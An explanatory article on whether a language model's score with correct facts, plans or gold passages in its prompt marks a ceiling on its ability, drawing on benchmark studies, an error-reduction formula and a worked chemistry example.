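# Supplying correct facts or plans in the prompt to estimate the limits of a language model's ability

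## Giving a model the facts or the plan in its prompt

Researchers usually measure a language model's ability by giving it questions or tasks and counting how many it gets right. This count reveals little about why the model got the others wrong, so some researchers repeat the test with the correct facts, or a correct step-by-step plan, written next to each question. A few then treat the second score as the limit of the model's ability, meaning the best it could do if it had all the knowledge it needed.

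The prompt is all the text a model receives before it starts to answer. It contains the question and can also include other material, such as instructions about the form of the answer, a newspaper article, or a manual. The model produces its answer piece by piece, and anything in the prompt can affect any piece.

A model also draws on its training. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts a huge body of text well. In the process, the weights come to store a lot of information about the world, which researchers call parametric knowledge because weights are also called parameters. A model that answers "Paris" when asked only for the capital of France is using parametric knowledge, since the word didn't appear in the prompt. Text in the prompt doesn't change the weights, so it affects the model's answers only while it is there. *KScope*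 (2025), a framework for classifying what models know, therefore assesses each model's parametric knowledge separately from its "contextual" knowledge, meaning what it can answer when given supporting text.

### Why a wrong answer is ambiguous

When a model answers a question wrongly without help, the score alone doesn't identify the cause. The model may never have stored the fact it needed, or it may have stored the fact but failed to recall it. It may also have had every fact but chosen a method that doesn't lead to the answer, or chosen a good method but made a mistake carrying it out, such as a division error.

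A language model can fail to produce a fact it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that can answer that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fails when asked which famous band played its first gig there. The fact is in the weights in some form, so counting this failure as missing knowledge would be a mistake and could lead to the wrong remedy. A missing fact calls for more training data or a bigger model, while a fact that is merely hard to reach may come back if the model reasons through intermediate steps before it answers.

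The causes of failure are even harder to separate when answers are longer. In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) asked models for lists of three to ten items, such as the songs for which Bruno Mars received a particular nomination as both performer and choreographer. A model can fail because it does not know the songs, or because it knows them but fails to filter them by year or arrange them as the question requires.

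A model might lack two kinds of knowledge, declarative and procedural. Declarative knowledge is knowing that something is so, such as facts, definitions and relations. Procedural knowledge is knowing how to do something. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made much the same distinction in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), and used an infinite regress to argue that no amount of "knowing that" adds up to "knowing how". Psychologists and neuroscientists later appealed to Ryle's distinction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*.

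In tests of language models, "procedural knowledge" has a narrower meaning. A prompt can't supply a skill such as swimming, so the term refers to a written sequence of steps or a written procedure that a model can reuse on similar tasks. *Meta-Cognitive Analysis* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which reports one of the main experiments of this type, defines the two kinds of knowledge so that they stay separate. It defines declarative knowledge as the basic facts that a question depends on, each independent of the others, and procedural knowledge as a general strategy for the task that contains no specific facts.

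### One question in four versions

A chemistry problem shows how this works in practice. How many grams of oxygen does 49 g of potassium chlorate release when it decomposes?

Chemists solve such problems by counting particles, because a chemical equation gives the proportions in which particles react and form, and grams do not follow those proportions. The unit for counting is the mole, a fixed (and very large) number of particles. The molar mass of a substance is the weight of one mole of it. A researcher could put the problem to a model in any of these forms:

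| Version | What the prompt adds to the question | What the model must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | Nothing | Recall the facts, find a method, do the arithmetic |
| With facts | Potassium chlorate (KClO₃) has a molar mass of 122.5 g per mole and oxygen gas (O₂) one of 32 g per mole. The balanced equation is 2 KClO₃ → 2 KCl + 3 O₂. | Find a method, do the arithmetic |
| With a plan | Convert the grams of the starting substance to moles. Apply the ratio in the balanced equation. Convert the moles of the product to grams. | Recall the facts, do the arithmetic |
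| With both | The facts and the plan | Match the facts to the steps, do the arithmetic |

Dividing 49 g of potassium chlorate by its molar mass, 122.5 g per mole, gives 0.4 mol. In the equation, every two units of potassium chlorate yield three molecules of oxygen, so 0.4 mol yields 0.4 × 3/2 = 0.6 mol of oxygen. Multiplying by oxygen's molar mass, 32 g per mole, gives 19.2 g.

Suppose that a model, given only the question, answers 12.8 g (0.4 × 32), treating one mole of potassium chlorate as if it gave one mole of oxygen. This answer alone doesn't show whether the model had the wrong equation or had the right one and left out the step that uses the ratio. If the model reaches 19.2 g once the balanced equation is in its prompt, the cause seems to be a missing or unrecalled fact. If it reaches 19.2 g with the plan alone, the cause seems to be the method, though this is less certain because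 a plan that mentions "the ratio in the balanced equation" might also prompt the model to recall the equation.

Some errors are easier to trace. An answer of 73.5 g is the 49 g of potassium chlorate × 3/2. This is an error of method, because it applies the mole ratio directly to grams, and it gives more oxygen than there was potassium chlorate. An answer of 1.92 g probably comes from a misplaced decimal point, which is an error of execution, meaning an error in carrying out the steps rather than choosing them. When the prompt supplies both the facts and the plan, execution is most of what the model has left to do.

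Researchers compare a model's total scores on sets of problems because a single problem shows little about the model. A hint is any text they add to help with a problem, whether it contains facts, a plan, or both. A model's unaided score is its score when the prompt contains only the problem. Its supplied score is its score on the same problems when the prompt also contains correct facts, a correct plan, or both, so one model can have several supplied scores on the same test.

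In an invented example, a model solves 40 of a hundred problems like the one above unaided, 65 with the facts, 50 with the plan and 80 with both. Supplying only the facts therefore adds 25 correct answers, and supplying only the plan adds 10. The model still gets 20 problems wrong when given both. A natural guess, which may be wrong, is that it can't solve those 20 for some reason other than missing knowledge.

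### Where researchers use the method

The practice is most common in question answering, where the hint is usually a document. Researchers call the document that contains the answer the "gold" passage, and a prompt that includes it an "oracle" prompt, which simulates a search engine that always finds the right document. *OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) generates multiple-choice questions from the previous day's news, so models are unlikely to have seen the facts in training. The prompt without help contains the question and an instruction to give the most accurate answer. The oracle prompt contains the word "Context", then the source article, then the question. Without the article, the one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 got 31.1% right and the 27-billion-parameter version got 54.0%, where guessing among four options would give 25%. With the article, most models above roughly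 three or four billion parameters reached 90 to 95%, but the very smallest reached only about 55 to 60%, often missing answers that were in the prompt.

A model's scores with and without the facts in its prompt can differ greatly. When Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran added the Wikipedia page behind each question to the prompt, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 34.6 to 84.7 out of 100, on a measure that penalises both missing and invented items. The page also changed how the models ranked. Gemma 4 31B scored lower than GPT-5.4 mini without it (16.0 to 27.0) but higher with it (80.5 to 75.8). Someone choosing a model to work from company documents could therefore pick the wrong one by looking only at the unaided scores.

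Plans appear mostly in tests of agents, which are models connected to software that lets them open files, run programs and work through a task over many steps. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with and without a "Skill", a folder of written instructions for a class of tasks, sometimes with scripts, templates or worked examples. The task instructions do not name the Skill, so its text enters the prompt only if the agent finds and opens it. Across 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and agent software, the average pass rate was 33.9% without Skills and 50.5% with them. The benchmark's rules require a Skill to teach a kind of problem and never give the solution to a particular one, because the test would otherwise mostly measure how well an agent copies.

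Developers also use hints when they test whether a model could do something dangerous. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, published with the two models in April 2025, describes a test in which a model must break into a simulated computer network. One condition gives the model the goal and a login key. Another adds a rough plan, and the last provides part of the code that solves the task. OpenAI's stated purpose was to see how much help the model needs. Partial code is a stronger hint than anything in the chemistry example because part of the solution is already written.

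### The question in dispute

Researchers who run very similar tests describe the result differently. *OKBench* labels the oracle score an upper bound in its charts. *RECON* (2026), a test of reasoning over long case files, replaces each file with the structured record it was generated from, and calls the outcome a "retrieval-perfect upper bound". This is the fairly modest claim that, for a given model, no system for finding information could do better than hand over exactly the right information. *Chain-of-Memory* (2026) makes a stronger claim. It gave two models only the passages that human annotators had marked as evidence, and took the scores to show the limits of the models' reasoning, a "ceiling" that the paper's own memory system approaches. Li, Lin and colleagues, in their 2024 experiment on facts and plans, also read such a score as a model's maximum capability when it is missing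 no knowledge, but only "roughly".

More cautiously, the score a model gets when supplied with the facts can be read as a reference point, a result from a fixed and described condition with which other results can be compared. In *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data*, Choubey, Peng and colleagues (2025) gave models exactly the evidence linked to each question about an invented software company, and presented this as a controlled comparison of reasoning. They then examined 50 questions on which Gemini 2.5 Flash scored zero despite having the evidence. The model reasoned faultily on 32, used the evidence incompletely on 16, and gave no answer on 2. Only the faulty reasoning is plainly a limit on the model's ability to reason. Incomplete use of the evidence might be one too, or it might have to do with how much text the model had to read and where the evidence was in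 it.

Correct help can lower a score. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-5.4 Mini passed 44.0% of workplace tasks with no written procedure and 39.5% with a handcrafted one, so its score with help can hardly be the most it could do. *KScope* likewise found that supporting text usually helped but in some cases seemed to confuse a model into guessing.

That case is extreme, and someone who treats the supplied score as a ceiling can reply that the procedure was poor. The harder problem is that the supplied score could be too low or too high. It would be too low if a model uses facts it learned in training better than facts it has just read. It would be too high if the hint gives away part of what the question was meant to test, as a plan may when choosing the plan was the difficult part. So the dispute is over whether the supplied score is the most a model could achieve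 if it knew everything relevant, or only what it achieved on one occasion with one particular text in its prompt.

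## The case for treating the supplied score as a ceiling

Researchers who treat the supplied score as a ceiling argue that when the prompt contains all the relevant knowledge, any remaining errors must come from something else, such as bad reasoning or arithmetic mistakes. More facts would not fix those errors, so they take the supplied score to be the highest that model could reach on that test through knowledge alone.

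An open-book exam works much the same way. If a student gets a question wrong with the textbook open at the right page, more memorising is unlikely to help. The student probably misread the page, didn't see how it applied, or made a mistake afterwards.

The comparison is also easy to run and fairly well controlled. The same model answers the same questions with and without the supplied text, so harder questions or a better model can't explain the difference, and the researcher needs no access to the weights. The comparison works whether the model never learned a fact or has stored it but can't recall it, because putting the fact in the prompt helps in both cases. The argument assumes that the supplied text is correct, complete and usable, and critics dispute how often that is true.

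### An experiment with facts and plans

*Meta-Cognitive Analysis* states this view most clearly, treating its scores as "roughly" a model's maximum capability. Li and colleagues describe the score a model gets with both hints as its maximum ability to use and combine the information it receives.

OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the hints from questions that already had answers and reasoning attached. It was shown two examples of a question and answer split into independent facts and a general strategy, and it split the rest in the same way. Because GPT-4 could see the answers, some of its hints may give them away.

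Facts can also reveal a plan. In the potassium chlorate problem, a list that gives the molar mass of the starting substance, then the balanced equation, then the molar mass of oxygen follows the order of the solution's steps. Li and colleagues noticed this in some datasets, so they mixed irrelevant facts into the lists and shuffled them. This made the comparison between facts and plans fairer, but it probably also made the facts harder to use, which is a problem if the resulting score is supposed to be a maximum.

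They then tested 32 models on 13 datasets, with each question in the same four versions as the potassium chlorate problem. The models included several versions of Meta's Llama, the Vicuna models derived from it, and GPT-3.5, all released in 2023 or earlier. The scores are now out of date, but researchers still argue from results of this kind in the same way.

### Measuring the effect of a hint

A raw gain in accuracy can mislead. A model that goes from 40% to 50% correct has removed a sixth of its errors, while one that goes from 90% to 95% has removed half of them with a smaller gain. Li and colleagues therefore measured relative error reduction, the share of the unaided errors that disappears when the model gets the hint. If e_o is the error rate on the question alone and e_p is the error rate with the plan, the score for the plan is

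score = (e_o − e_p) / e_o

If a plan lowers a model's error rate from 40% to 30%, the score is (0.40 − 0.30) / 0.40 = 0.25, which means the plan removed a quarter of the errors. The scores for facts and for both hints together use the same formula, but replace the 30% with the model's error rate when given those hints.

The formula looks different in terms of accuracy, which is one minus the error rate. The drop in errors equals the rise in accuracy, and the original error rate equals the distance between the old accuracy and a perfect score. The same quantity is therefore

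score = (new accuracy − old accuracy) / (1 − old accuracy)

In the example, accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, and 0.10 / 0.40 is again 0.25. Physics teachers call this ratio normalized gain. Hake (1998) used it to compare 62 introductory physics courses with 6,542 students in total, dividing each class's average gain between two tests by the largest possible gain. Unlike the courses those students took between the tests, a hint has no lasting effect on the model.

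The ratio also hides losses. PhysPort's *Normalized gain*, a guide for physics teachers, warns that the measure does not account for students who do worse on the second test. A model can likewise do worse on some questions when given a hint. Suppose it answers 60 of 100 questions correctly unaided and 70 with a plan. The plan may have fixed ten answers and spoiled none, or it may have fixed 18 and spoiled eight. In the second case, the model has answered 78 different questions correctly with or without the plan, so 70 looks too low for a ceiling. But 78 may be too high, since some of the eight could have been lucky guesses. In a study of physics students that PhysPort cites, the researchers also could not tell real losses from lucky guesses on the earlier test.

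### What the hints did in 2024

No score from this formula can exceed 1, because a hint can't remove more errors than the model made. Yet the published table contains values such as 5.14. Li and colleagues must have rescaled the figures, probably to percentages, though they don't give the unit. Comparisons within the table hold whatever the unit is. These are seven of the 13 datasets, with scores averaged over models:

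| Dataset | Type of question | Plan | Facts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Elementary arithmetic | 5.14 | 2.15 | 6.68 |
| MultiArith | Elementary arithmetic | 5.15 | 3.70 | 7.69 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday common sense | 1.17 | −0.06 | 1.45 |
| TruthfulQA | Popular misconceptions | −0.01 | 2.61 | 2.50 |
| MMLU, social sciences | Exam questions | 0.64 | 3.46 | 3.56 |
| MATH-1 | High-school mathematics, easiest level | 0.89 | 3.36 | 4.62 |
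| MATH-3 | High-school mathematics, middle level | 1.33 | 4.52 | 6.07 |

If the figures are percentages, even the largest, 7.69, means that only about one error in thirteen disappeared. Treating the supplied score as a ceiling would then imply that missing knowledge caused very few of these models' errors, even in elementary arithmetic.

Facts helped more than plans on most datasets (ten of the 13 in the paper's table, though its text says nine). On MATH-1, facts helped almost four times as much as plans. Plans helped more than twice as much as facts on GSM8K, which makes sense because an arithmetic problem about sharing out apples requires hardly any facts, and the difficulty is in choosing what to add or divide.

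The mathematics result is harder to explain, because high-school problems need a method too. Li and colleagues suggest that the models were too weak to follow the logic of the harder plans. This fits the ceiling view quite well, since more knowledge won't help a model that can't follow a correct plan. But it makes a low score for plans ambiguous, because the model may not have needed the plan or may not have been able to use it.

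Li and colleagues compared Llama models of 7 to 65 billion parameters and found that larger models removed a greater share of their errors with either kind of hint, although they might be expected to gain less because they already know more. The benefit from facts grew faster with model size than the benefit from plans. Baichuan 2, a seven-billion-parameter model, also made better use of hints as its training went on. The supplied score therefore reflects how well a model uses text in its prompt, and a ceiling found this way applies only to that model at that stage of its training.

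Two rows of the table are hard to square with treating the supplied score as a ceiling. On TruthfulQA, models did slightly worse with both hints (2.50) than with the facts alone (2.61), which shouldn't happen if the score with both hints is a ceiling. On CommonsenseQA, models made slightly more errors with correct facts than without help. The differences are tiny, and without margins of error nobody can rule out chance. A defender can also point to the word "roughly". Still, anyone who wants a maximum from data like these should probably take the best score across the conditions rather than assume that the most help gives the highest score.

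In a newer experiment, plans helped more than facts, reversing the earlier result. In *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 write either a short passage of background facts or a general plan for each problem. GPT-5.2 saw the question but not the answer, and was told not to compute anything when writing a plan. The problems came from AIME 2024 (a set of 30 competition mathematics problems), a test of graduate-level science and a test of programming. Plans gave the larger average gain for all six models, and the larger gain in 14 of the 18 pairings of model and test.

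The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. In the 2024 experiment, the facts came from worked solutions and were meant to be exactly those each question needed. In the other, GPT-5.2 wrote general background that "might be relevant", which could easily omit the one fact a model lacked. An incomplete hint can still show that a kind of knowledge helps, but the resulting score can't be treated as a ceiling, because the argument by elimination requires that no needed fact is missing.

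The strongest reasoning model in the test, QwQ-32B, gained little from either hint. Its average score rose by 1.9 points with facts and 2.8 with plans. On AIME, its score fell by 1.3 points with facts and 2.3 with plans. AIME had only 30 problems, so a fall of 2.3 points is less than one problem and may well be chance, even though Wu and colleagues averaged over eight attempts at each problem.

### Supplying the source page

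More recent benchmarks mostly supply documents, not plans. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran drew the 9,045 questions in *ListQA* from tables in Wikipedia. An annotator wrote each question and its answer, and a second person checked them. To score a model, a program pairs each item in the model's list with the closest item in the correct list, and another language model judges whether each pair matches.

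For nine of the models, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran then put the source page in the prompt and told the model to answer only from that page. Every model improved, by 34 to 65 points out of 100. The last column below shows each model's relative error reduction, which is the share of the missing points that it recovered.

| Model | Question alone | With the page | Points gained | Share of missing points recovered |
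|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6 | 84.7 | 50.1 | 77% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.0 | 80.5 | 64.5 | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.0 | 75.8 | 48.8 | 67% |
| Magistral Small 24B | 15.8 | 63.5 | 47.7 | 57% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 3.3 | 37.6 | 34.3 | 35% |

Gemma gained 14 points more than Claude when given the page, but only because it started from a lower score. Gemma and Magistral scored nearly the same without the page, but their scores differed by 17 points with it.

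Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran conclude that recall is the main bottleneck, and a good comparison supports this. They also let some models reason at length before answering, which did little to make up for missing facts. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by 3.3 points and Gemma 4 31B's by 2.7, while supplying the page raised them by 50.1 and 64.5.

Supplying the page also shows why some questions are hard. Part of the benchmark asks for a plain list, and part asks for details about every item, such as who received each award nomination and whether they won. Without the page, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43.0 on the plain lists and 22.4 on the detailed ones. With it, the model scored 86.0 and 82.8, so almost all of the extra difficulty of the detailed questions came from missing knowledge. For the small Ministral 3 3B, the gap between the two kinds of question grew from 4.6 points without the page to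 15.0 with it, because the model had so little knowledge of its own that the difficulty of assembling a detailed answer only showed once it was given the facts.

These scores are only approximate ceilings. The researchers could find the source page for only 98% of the questions, and some models may have received shortened versions of very long pages. A check of 481 reference answers found mistakes in 1.7%. Models were also told to use only the page, whereas a true ceiling would have to let them add what they already knew. Correcting for these problems would probably change Claude's score of 84.7 slightly, but it could hardly explain the 62 points that Ministral 3 3B still missed.

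### When the evidence is complete

A model given the right document can still fail because the document doesn't contain enough information to answer the question. Choubey and colleagues designed their benchmark, HERB, to rule this out. Language models wrote its 39,190 Slack messages, meeting transcripts, documents and other records, which belong to an invented software company with 530 employees and 30 products. People designed the questions first. The system then produced the records needed to answer them, linked each question to its evidence, and derived the correct answer from that evidence by fixed steps that people had specified. All 815 answerable questions can therefore be answered from their evidence by known steps.

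The researchers tested the same models in four situations. In the hardest, an agent had to search the records of the whole company. In an easier version it searched only the records of the right product. They also put all of that product's records directly into the prompt, and finally only the linked evidence, which came to about 0.2% of the company's text. The scores are averages out of 100 over four types of question:

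| Model | Agent searches the company | Agent searches one product | One product's records in the prompt | Only the evidence in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.4 | 41.9 | 76.6 | 85.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.0 | 34.8 | 58.7 | 76.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 25.3 | 35.3 | 18.2 | 70.1 |
| GPT-4o | 33.0 | 43.4 | 38.8 | 61.7 |

When the prompt contained only the evidence, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score but still missed 14 points. On the ceiling view, those points are the model's failures, and no search engine could recover them.

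The mistakes mostly support this. When asked which customer had the most active bugs, Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 counted only bugs that customers had reported again after a fix, and left out those nobody had fixed. They also mistook employees who discussed an earlier release for the people who built it. In both cases they failed to work out what the records implied. But Choubey and colleagues examined 50 questions on which DeepSeek-R1 had scored zero and found that it hadn't answered 15 of them. In some cases it had used its whole output allowance on reasoning. With a larger allowance, it might have answered some of these correctly, so the supplied score partly reflects a setting the researchers chose.

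### Deciding what to repair

The strongest practical argument for the ceiling view is that it helps developers decide what to improve. A system that answers badly may need a better search tool, more training or a model that reasons better, all of which take time and money. If the supplied score is a ceiling, the gap between it and the ordinary score is the most that better search could add.

On HERB, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed places when the evidence was supplied. With an agent searching the whole company's data, GPT-4o scored highest of all the models and Gemini was nearly eight points behind. Gemini led GPT-4o by 24 points when neither had to search. A company that switched from GPT-4o to Gemini and kept the same search tool would have made its system worse, but it would have had good reason to switch after fixing the search.

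*Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) turns this kind of comparison into a fixed procedure. Each model gets the question alone, then with the key concepts, then with documents that contain those concepts, and then with irrelevant documents mixed in. Suppose a model scores 30, 70, 60 and 45 out of 100, in that order. The 40 points gained from the concepts count as missing knowledge. The score drops 10 points when the model has to find the concepts in documents, and another 15 when irrelevant documents are added. The 30 points still missing when the concepts are supplied count as failures of reasoning.

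The same system can need different improvements for different tasks. In *RECON*, the best models scored 59 to 64 points below the supplied condition on tasks such as resolving conflicts between sources. On counterfactual questions and questions about time constraints, the gap was only 13 to 18 points, because even the best supplied scores were just 41.2% and 33.3%. Perfect search would still have left most of those answers wrong. Part of the larger gaps may come from the structured form of the supplied records, which a better search tool wouldn't provide.

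Sometimes a system finds the right page and still answers wrongly. *VELD-QA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents with charts and other visual material, compares models' scores when they receive exactly the right pages with their scores when they receive the top three pages from a search tool. With the search tool, the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored only 2 to 4 points lower when the three pages included all the right ones, but 35 to 39 points lower when the tool missed one. For those models, the search clearly needs fixing. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 26 points lower even when the three pages included every right one. In 87% of such errors by the Gemini models, the model cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it. A search tool that found the right page more often would do little for Gemini, but one that returned fewer unnecessary pages might help a lot.

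Systems that store a user's past conversations have a similar weakness. In *MemTrace* (2026), a model with the right evidence in its prompt answered 80 to 85% of difficult questions about earlier conversations, while memory systems already in use answered between 0 and 33.8%. *MemTrace* also examined the questions for which a simple search did reach the evidence, and found that most of the errors were not caused by evidence being out of reach. Developers would do better to work on how these systems pick out the relevant part of a conversation once they have it.

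A low supplied score suggests that the fault is in the model. *RepoReasoner* (2026) tests whether models can predict the output of code that is spread over several files. The models failed nearly a third of the tasks even with exactly the necessary files in the prompt, so search can't be at fault. The paper describes the result for DeepSeek-R1, a model from January 2025, as a "performance ceiling". It attributes the failures to weak reasoning across files, but also warns that training a model specifically to reason can be counterproductive, so knowing that the fault is in the model doesn't settle how to fix it.

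Very small models can fail before they do any reasoning. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) classifies 2,588 wrong answers that four models gave when the prompt contained the correct passage. In 61 to 100% of cases, depending on the model, the answer had no meaningful overlap with the passage, as if the model had ignored it. Better search won't help such a model, and training it to use supplied text is more promising. Some of the other failures are less serious. The largest of the four models, with seven billion parameters, refused to answer in 24% of its failures even though the answer was in the passage. On questions it couldn't already answer, it scored 14.6% with the passage supplied, and would have scored about 21% if partial answers and correct answers with extra words had also counted.

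## The case for treating it as a reference point only

The argument by elimination assumes that a model given one particular text scores as well as it would if it had all the relevant knowledge. Researchers who treat the score with supplied text only as a reference point can reply that this assumption holds only under four conditions.

### What a ceiling requires

The potassium chlorate problem shows how each condition could fail. In the last column, "too low" and "too high" are relative to the score the same model would get if it really had all the knowledge it needed.

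| Condition | How it could fail | Effect on the supplied score |
|---|---|---|
| The text contains everything the model needs | The list of facts leaves out the molar mass of oxygen | Too low |
| Adding correct text never lowers the score | The list includes the molar mass of potassium chloride, which is correct but irrelevant, and the model works it into the calculation | Too low |
| The text carries knowledge and not the answer | The plan tells the model to multiply by 3/2, which it should have worked out from the equation | Too high |
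| The model uses the text as well as it would use knowledge of its own | The model uses the text worse, or better, than it would use its own knowledge | Either |

Correct help can do harm, and engineers knew of similar cases before today's language models existed. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) examined an image-captioning system in which each component works on the output of the one before, and noted that better output from one component doesn't guarantee a better caption. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, models did slightly worse on TruthfulQA with both hints than with the facts alone.

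The last condition can fail in two ways. A model that learned the balanced equation in training probably saw it in many worked problems, so it may apply the equation more readily than a model that has just read it in the prompt. The supplied score would then be too low. But a model that has learned thousands of equations still has to pick out the right one, while the prompt contains only that one. Supplying the equation removes that step, which would make the supplied score too high.

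These errors push the score both up and down, so it is neither an upper limit nor a minimum for what the model could do. It would be one or the other if they all pushed the same way. Suppose a model could reach 80 out of 100 with full knowledge. If a missing fact lowers its score by 6 points and a revealing phrase in the plan raises it by 9, it scores 83. Without the revealing phrase, it would score 74. A researcher who sees only one of these scores can't tell whether to correct it up or down, because nobody can observe the 80.

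### Xia's ratio

The fullest account of the supplied score as a reference point comes from Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*. The paper asks how much of the benefit that evidence could bring survives when the evidence reaches the model in a realistic form. Each model answers the same questions in four versions, with the same scoring:

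- **No evidence:** the question alone.
- **Full context:** a long text that has the supporting passages somewhere in it.
- **Retrieved evidence:** three short extracts that a keyword search picks from the long text.
- **Isolated evidence:** only the passages marked as supporting the correct answer.

The scores combine into a ratio:

ratio = (S_c − S_no) / (S_oracle − S_no)

S_no is the score without evidence, S_oracle is the score with isolated evidence, and S_c is the score with either the full context or retrieved evidence, whichever is under study. A ratio of 1 means the model got the whole benefit of the isolated evidence, and 0 means it got none. The formula resembles relative error reduction, but it compares the gain with the gain from isolated evidence rather than with the distance to a perfect score.

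Xia uses two imaginary systems to show why all three scores are necessary. Both score 0.60 on long texts, but one scores 0.10 without evidence and the other 0.50, so the text adds 0.50 for the first and only 0.10 for the second. If both could reach 0.90 with isolated evidence, the first would get 0.50/0.80 = 63% of the available benefit from the long text and the second 0.10/0.40 = 25%. The gain alone isn't enough either. Two systems might both gain 0.30 when isolated evidence would have added 0.40 for one and 0.80 for the other, so the first would get 75% of the available benefit and the second 38%.

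The ratio is meaningless when a model scores no higher with isolated evidence than with no evidence, because there is then no benefit to recover. If the two scores are equal, the formula divides by zero. If isolated evidence lowers the score, the ratio's sign flips. This happened with Qwen3-14B on ten groups of comparison questions. The model averaged 0.742 without evidence, 0.703 with isolated evidence, 0.729 with the full context and 0.825 with retrieved evidence. The formula would give the full context a ratio of +0.33, although it slightly lowered the score, and retrieved evidence −2.13, although it raised the score. These groups contained only 16 questions, and they stand out because isolated evidence failed on them, so some of the drop may be chance.

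The study covered five open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters. They answered 200 synthetic questions and two sets adapted from existing benchmarks, with 200 questions from HotpotQA and 500 from 2WikiMultiHopQA, most of which require a model to combine facts from several passages. Five models answering 900 questions in four versions gave 18,000 answers. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-14B, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives partial credit:

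| Questions | No evidence | Full context | Retrieved evidence | Isolated evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.000 | 0.538 | 0.975 | 0.903 |
| HotpotQA | 0.241 | 0.733 | 0.590 | 0.767 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.186 | 0.549 | 0.378 | 0.774 |

On the synthetic questions, the search extracts scored higher than the isolated evidence, with a ratio of 1.08. This could not happen if isolated evidence set a true ceiling. However, this is the only one of the 12 average ratios Xia lists that is above 1, and isolated evidence also had the higher average score in the other 18 combinations of model, question set and version. Averages can hide individual questions on which the longer text scored higher, and the paper's main results count any ratio above 1 as exactly 1.

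Void ratios were more common. Xia sorted the questions into groups of similar ones and calculated a ratio for each group. The ratio was void for at most one of the 134 synthetic groups with any model, but for nine or ten of the 38 HotpotQA groups with the three main models. With 500 HotpotQA questions instead of 200, it was void for three to eight of 46 groups, so small groups caused part of the problem. In a supplementary test that calculated the ratio for each question separately, it was void for 34 to 45% of the questions in the two adapted sets, depending on the model and the set. The model could probably already answer many of these questions. The supplied score is not evidence of a limit on questions with void ratios, because the supplied text either made no difference or lowered the score.

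Xia therefore calls the isolated evidence a reference and "not a guaranteed ceiling".

### How a longer text can beat the right passages

Annotators usually mark the sentences that justify an answer, but a sentence that is clear on the full page may be unclear on its own. Suppose they mark "She resigned the following year" but not the sentence before it, which gives the name and date. A model given only the marked sentence can't identify who resigned or when, while a model given the whole paragraph can. *SPIRE* (2026), a system for finding evidence in documents, adds the surrounding text to a selected sentence for this reason. A longer text may also state the same fact twice, or include the name the question uses for a person when the marked sentence uses a different one.

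*AuthTrace* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) has some evidence of this. It tests models on 2,099 questions about the non-fiction of five modern Chinese writers. On questions that one document could answer, a model scored 81.6 out of 100 when given only the necessary quotations. It scored 78.6 when given whole articles from a search system, although only 1.2% of that text directly supported the answer. A second system found the same share of the evidence and returned much less irrelevant material, but the model scored 73.0 with it. The surrounding text in the whole articles may have helped the model interpret the quotations. However, the second system also rewrites its sources, which could have lost some details.

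Sometimes the prompt lacks the information the model needs. *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (2026) gave models the correct paragraph of a scientific article and asked them to extract the statistical evidence. The models scored only 0.47 to 0.55 out of 1, which the paper calls an upper bound "under perfect paragraph selection". But the researchers had removed all tables and figures beforehand, so no model could have extracted any statistics that appeared only there.

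The clearest case against the ceiling comes from an experiment that chose passages to suit each model. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested four models on questions that people had typed into Google. These are the results for Qwen3-32B:

| Text in the prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 34.5% |
| All passages that human annotators marked as correct | 73.6% |
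| Only the marked passages that helped this model | 79.2% |
| Marked passages or search results that helped this model | 82.2% |

A passage counted as helpful if the model answered wrongly without it and correctly with it. Removing the other marked passages raised the score by 5.6 points without adding any information. Part of that gain probably came from questions the model could already answer. No passage could count as helpful on those questions, so all their marked passages were removed, and Zhang and colleagues found that correct passages sometimes made models do slightly worse on such questions. Adding helpful search results raised the score by another three points.

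The 73.6% was therefore not the most this model could score with text in its prompt. The 82.2% may not be a fair maximum either, because the researchers used the correct answers to choose the passages, and a passage that led to the right answer by luck counted as helpful. Each model also did best with passages chosen for it, and did worse with passages chosen for another model than with passages chosen by people. A benchmark that gives all models the same text is therefore unlikely to show every model at its best, which is a problem if the results are treated as the models' limits.

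### Three meanings of "upper bound"

Part of the dispute is about words, because researchers use "upper bound" for at least three different limits:

- **Best possible retrieval:** no search tool could get a higher score out of this model.
- **Best possible knowledge:** this model could not score higher however much it knew.
- **Best possible performance:** nothing at all could make this model score higher, including better instructions, more time to reason, or tools such as a calculator.

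Giving a model the correct passages comes close to measuring the limit on retrieval, because they are roughly what a perfect search tool would find. *Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG* (2025) calls the result with these passages an upper bound for retrieval and treats a human-written summary as a separate standard. The limit is approximate, since the passages that annotators choose may not be the ones that help a particular model most.

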